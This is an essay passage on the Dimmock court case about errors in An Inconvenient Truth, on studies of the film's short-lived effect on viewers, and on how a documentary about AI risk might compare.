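The film probably had little effect on American opinion as a whole, since only about a tenth of adults saw it in cinemas. But according to Leiserowitz, it received more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

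### *An Inconvenient Truth* goes to court

In 2007 the British government sent Gore's documentary to every state secondary school in England. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor, asked the High Court to rule that this was unlawful, because schools may not promote "partisan political views" and must present opposing views in a balanced way. In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills*, Burton (2007) assessed the film's accuracy in detail after hearing both sides argue about it, which is very rare for a documentary.

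Burton had no doubt that Gore's account of the causes and likely effects of climate change was "broadly accurate", as the government's expert had said. Dimmock's lawyers alleged a long list of errors, and Burton thought nine worth examining. He compared each with the IPCC's latest report, which both sides accepted as the scientific consensus. He also put "errors" in quotation marks and explained that he was not there to settle scientific questions. The Times' *Al Gore’s inconvenient judgment* (2007) described the film as "littered with nine inconvenient untruths".

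#### Three of the nine

Gore states that the citizens of some low-lying Pacific nations "have all had to evacuate to New Zealand". Burton found no evidence that this had happened. The claim clearly fails the test of facts, and a researcher on the film could have caught the error in an afternoon.

The rising sea is a harder case. Gore asks what would happen if Greenland's ice, or half of it and half of West Antarctica's, broke up and melted, and the film shows Manhattan, Shanghai and other places under water. Burton called this "distinctly alarmist". The scene passes the test of facts, since Gore opens it with an "if" and the ice does hold enough water to raise the sea by about seven metres. But it fails the test of evidence because Gore leaves out that, according to the IPCC, this would take millennia. An audience watching the water cover a city they know, while he talks about refugees, will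 assume that he means their own lifetimes.

The third example is the Atlantic current from *The Day After Tomorrow*. Gore explains that it shut down at the end of the last ice age, when North American ice melted into the sea. He jokes that this won't happen again because those glaciers are gone, then points to Greenland. He presents a shutdown as a serious possibility without indicating how likely it is. Burton replied that the IPCC thought it very unlikely that the current would shut down "in the future", though it would probably slow.

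But Burton also left out that the IPCC's "very unlikely" applied only to the twenty-first century, and that its report said nobody could assess longer-term changes with confidence. The evidence has changed since then, and in 2021 the IPCC had only medium confidence that the current would not collapse abruptly before 2100. A judge assessing the film today would still object to the joke, but probably more gently.

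Most of the other six points concern something viewers can see, such as the flooding of New Orleans by Hurricane Katrina, the shrinking of Lake Chad or a polar bear swimming in search of ice. Gore used each loss to illustrate a general trend, with too little evidence that the trend had caused it. Documentary makers will always be tempted to do this because they cannot film a global average.

All nine departures make the danger look greater or more certain than the IPCC did. But Dimmock's lawyers had no reason to look for places where Gore was too cautious, so the list doesn't show that he exaggerated whenever he departed from the IPCC.

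#### What the judge asked for

Burton did not ban the film, but he found that the original arrangement would have broken the law because the guidance for teachers dealt with none of the nine points adequately. The government rewrote the guidance and agreed to send every school a printed copy. The new note on sea level says that a rise of seven metres would take millennia, but that much smaller rises could flood many millions more people every year by the 2080s. In about four sentences, it corrects the exaggeration without suggesting that there is nothing to worry about.

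Dimmock's barrister wanted equal time for the opposing view. Burton held that "balanced" means "fair and dispassionate", and that a teacher could give very little time to the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. The legal blog Head of Legal criticised the judgment as micromanagement of teaching. That may be a fair complaint about the law, but the procedure was a good way to check a documentary. Burton compared particular statements with a source that both sides accepted, and wrote down what viewers might wrongly conclude.

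### What Gore's viewers learned, and for how long

Jessica Nolan tested cinema-goers and students for *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010). The film taught people something about the causes of global warming and left them more willing to act. But a follow-up a month later found that this willingness didn't necessarily turn into action, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on*.

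The economist Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for projects meant to cancel out the buyer's emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas near cinemas that showed it, relative to other areas. This is better evidence than a survey because buyers had to pay. Cinemas may have chosen to show the film where people already cared about the climate, but that alone wouldn't explain a sudden rise just after the release. Jacobsen found little sign that the effect lasted.

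Howell found similar fading with *The Age of Stupid* (2009), a British film about climate change. Viewers left the cinema more concerned and more motivated to act, but ten to fourteen weeks later these effects had gone.

National polls are much harder to interpret. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) reports that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 36% in March 2006, two months before the film reached cinemas, to 41% a year later. But that share had already risen ten points between 2004 and 2006, and by 2011 it had fallen to 25%. Pew found that the share who blamed human activity for global warming rose from 41% to 50% in the months after the film came out. Gore may have contributed, but so may a great deal of other news, and neither poll can separate their effects.

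### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

A film about AI would probably also make people think about the danger for a few weeks, and its publicity would have some of the same effect on people who never saw it. But enough people would have to watch the film, and in its first two weeks *The AI Doc* sold roughly one ticket for every thousand people who watched *The Day After* in a single evening.

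The comparison is weaker for what the audience needs to learn. *The Day After* could leave out the cause of the war because everyone knew that the missiles existed and that governments had threatened to use them. Viewers only needed help imagining the result. People can already picture a city ruined by AI, but they mostly can't explain why a machine would do such a thing. An AI film built like *The Day After* would show the destruction vividly but leave out the explanation its viewers need.

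Checking the film would also be harder. Burton could check Gore's claims against the IPCC's report because both sides accepted it. A judge could use the *International AI Safety Report* in the same way for claims about existing systems, for example to correct a documentary that presented a laboratory test as a real crime. But experts disagree too widely about whether AI could end humanity for any report to supply a consensus. Burton's green cheese example would not apply to that dispute, because neither side is a fringe that a film could fairly dismiss in a sentence.

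Nobody doubted that a nuclear warhead could destroy a city, but the likelihood of nuclear war and some of its effects were uncertain. In surveys from around the time of *The Day After*, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, while people in Chicago put it at one in two, and no expert could have told them who was right. The theory that smoke from burning cities would cause a "nuclear winter" was new and disputed. The uncertainty about AI is more basic, because informed people disagree about whether an AI capable of causing a catastrophe can exist.

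The public's opinions about AI also seem less settled, since small changes in a poll's wording can change the results a lot. By 1983 Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for almost forty years and had mostly made up their minds about them, which is one reason *The Day After* frightened viewers without changing their politics. A film about AI that reached as large an audience might change more opinions, whether or not it got the argument right.
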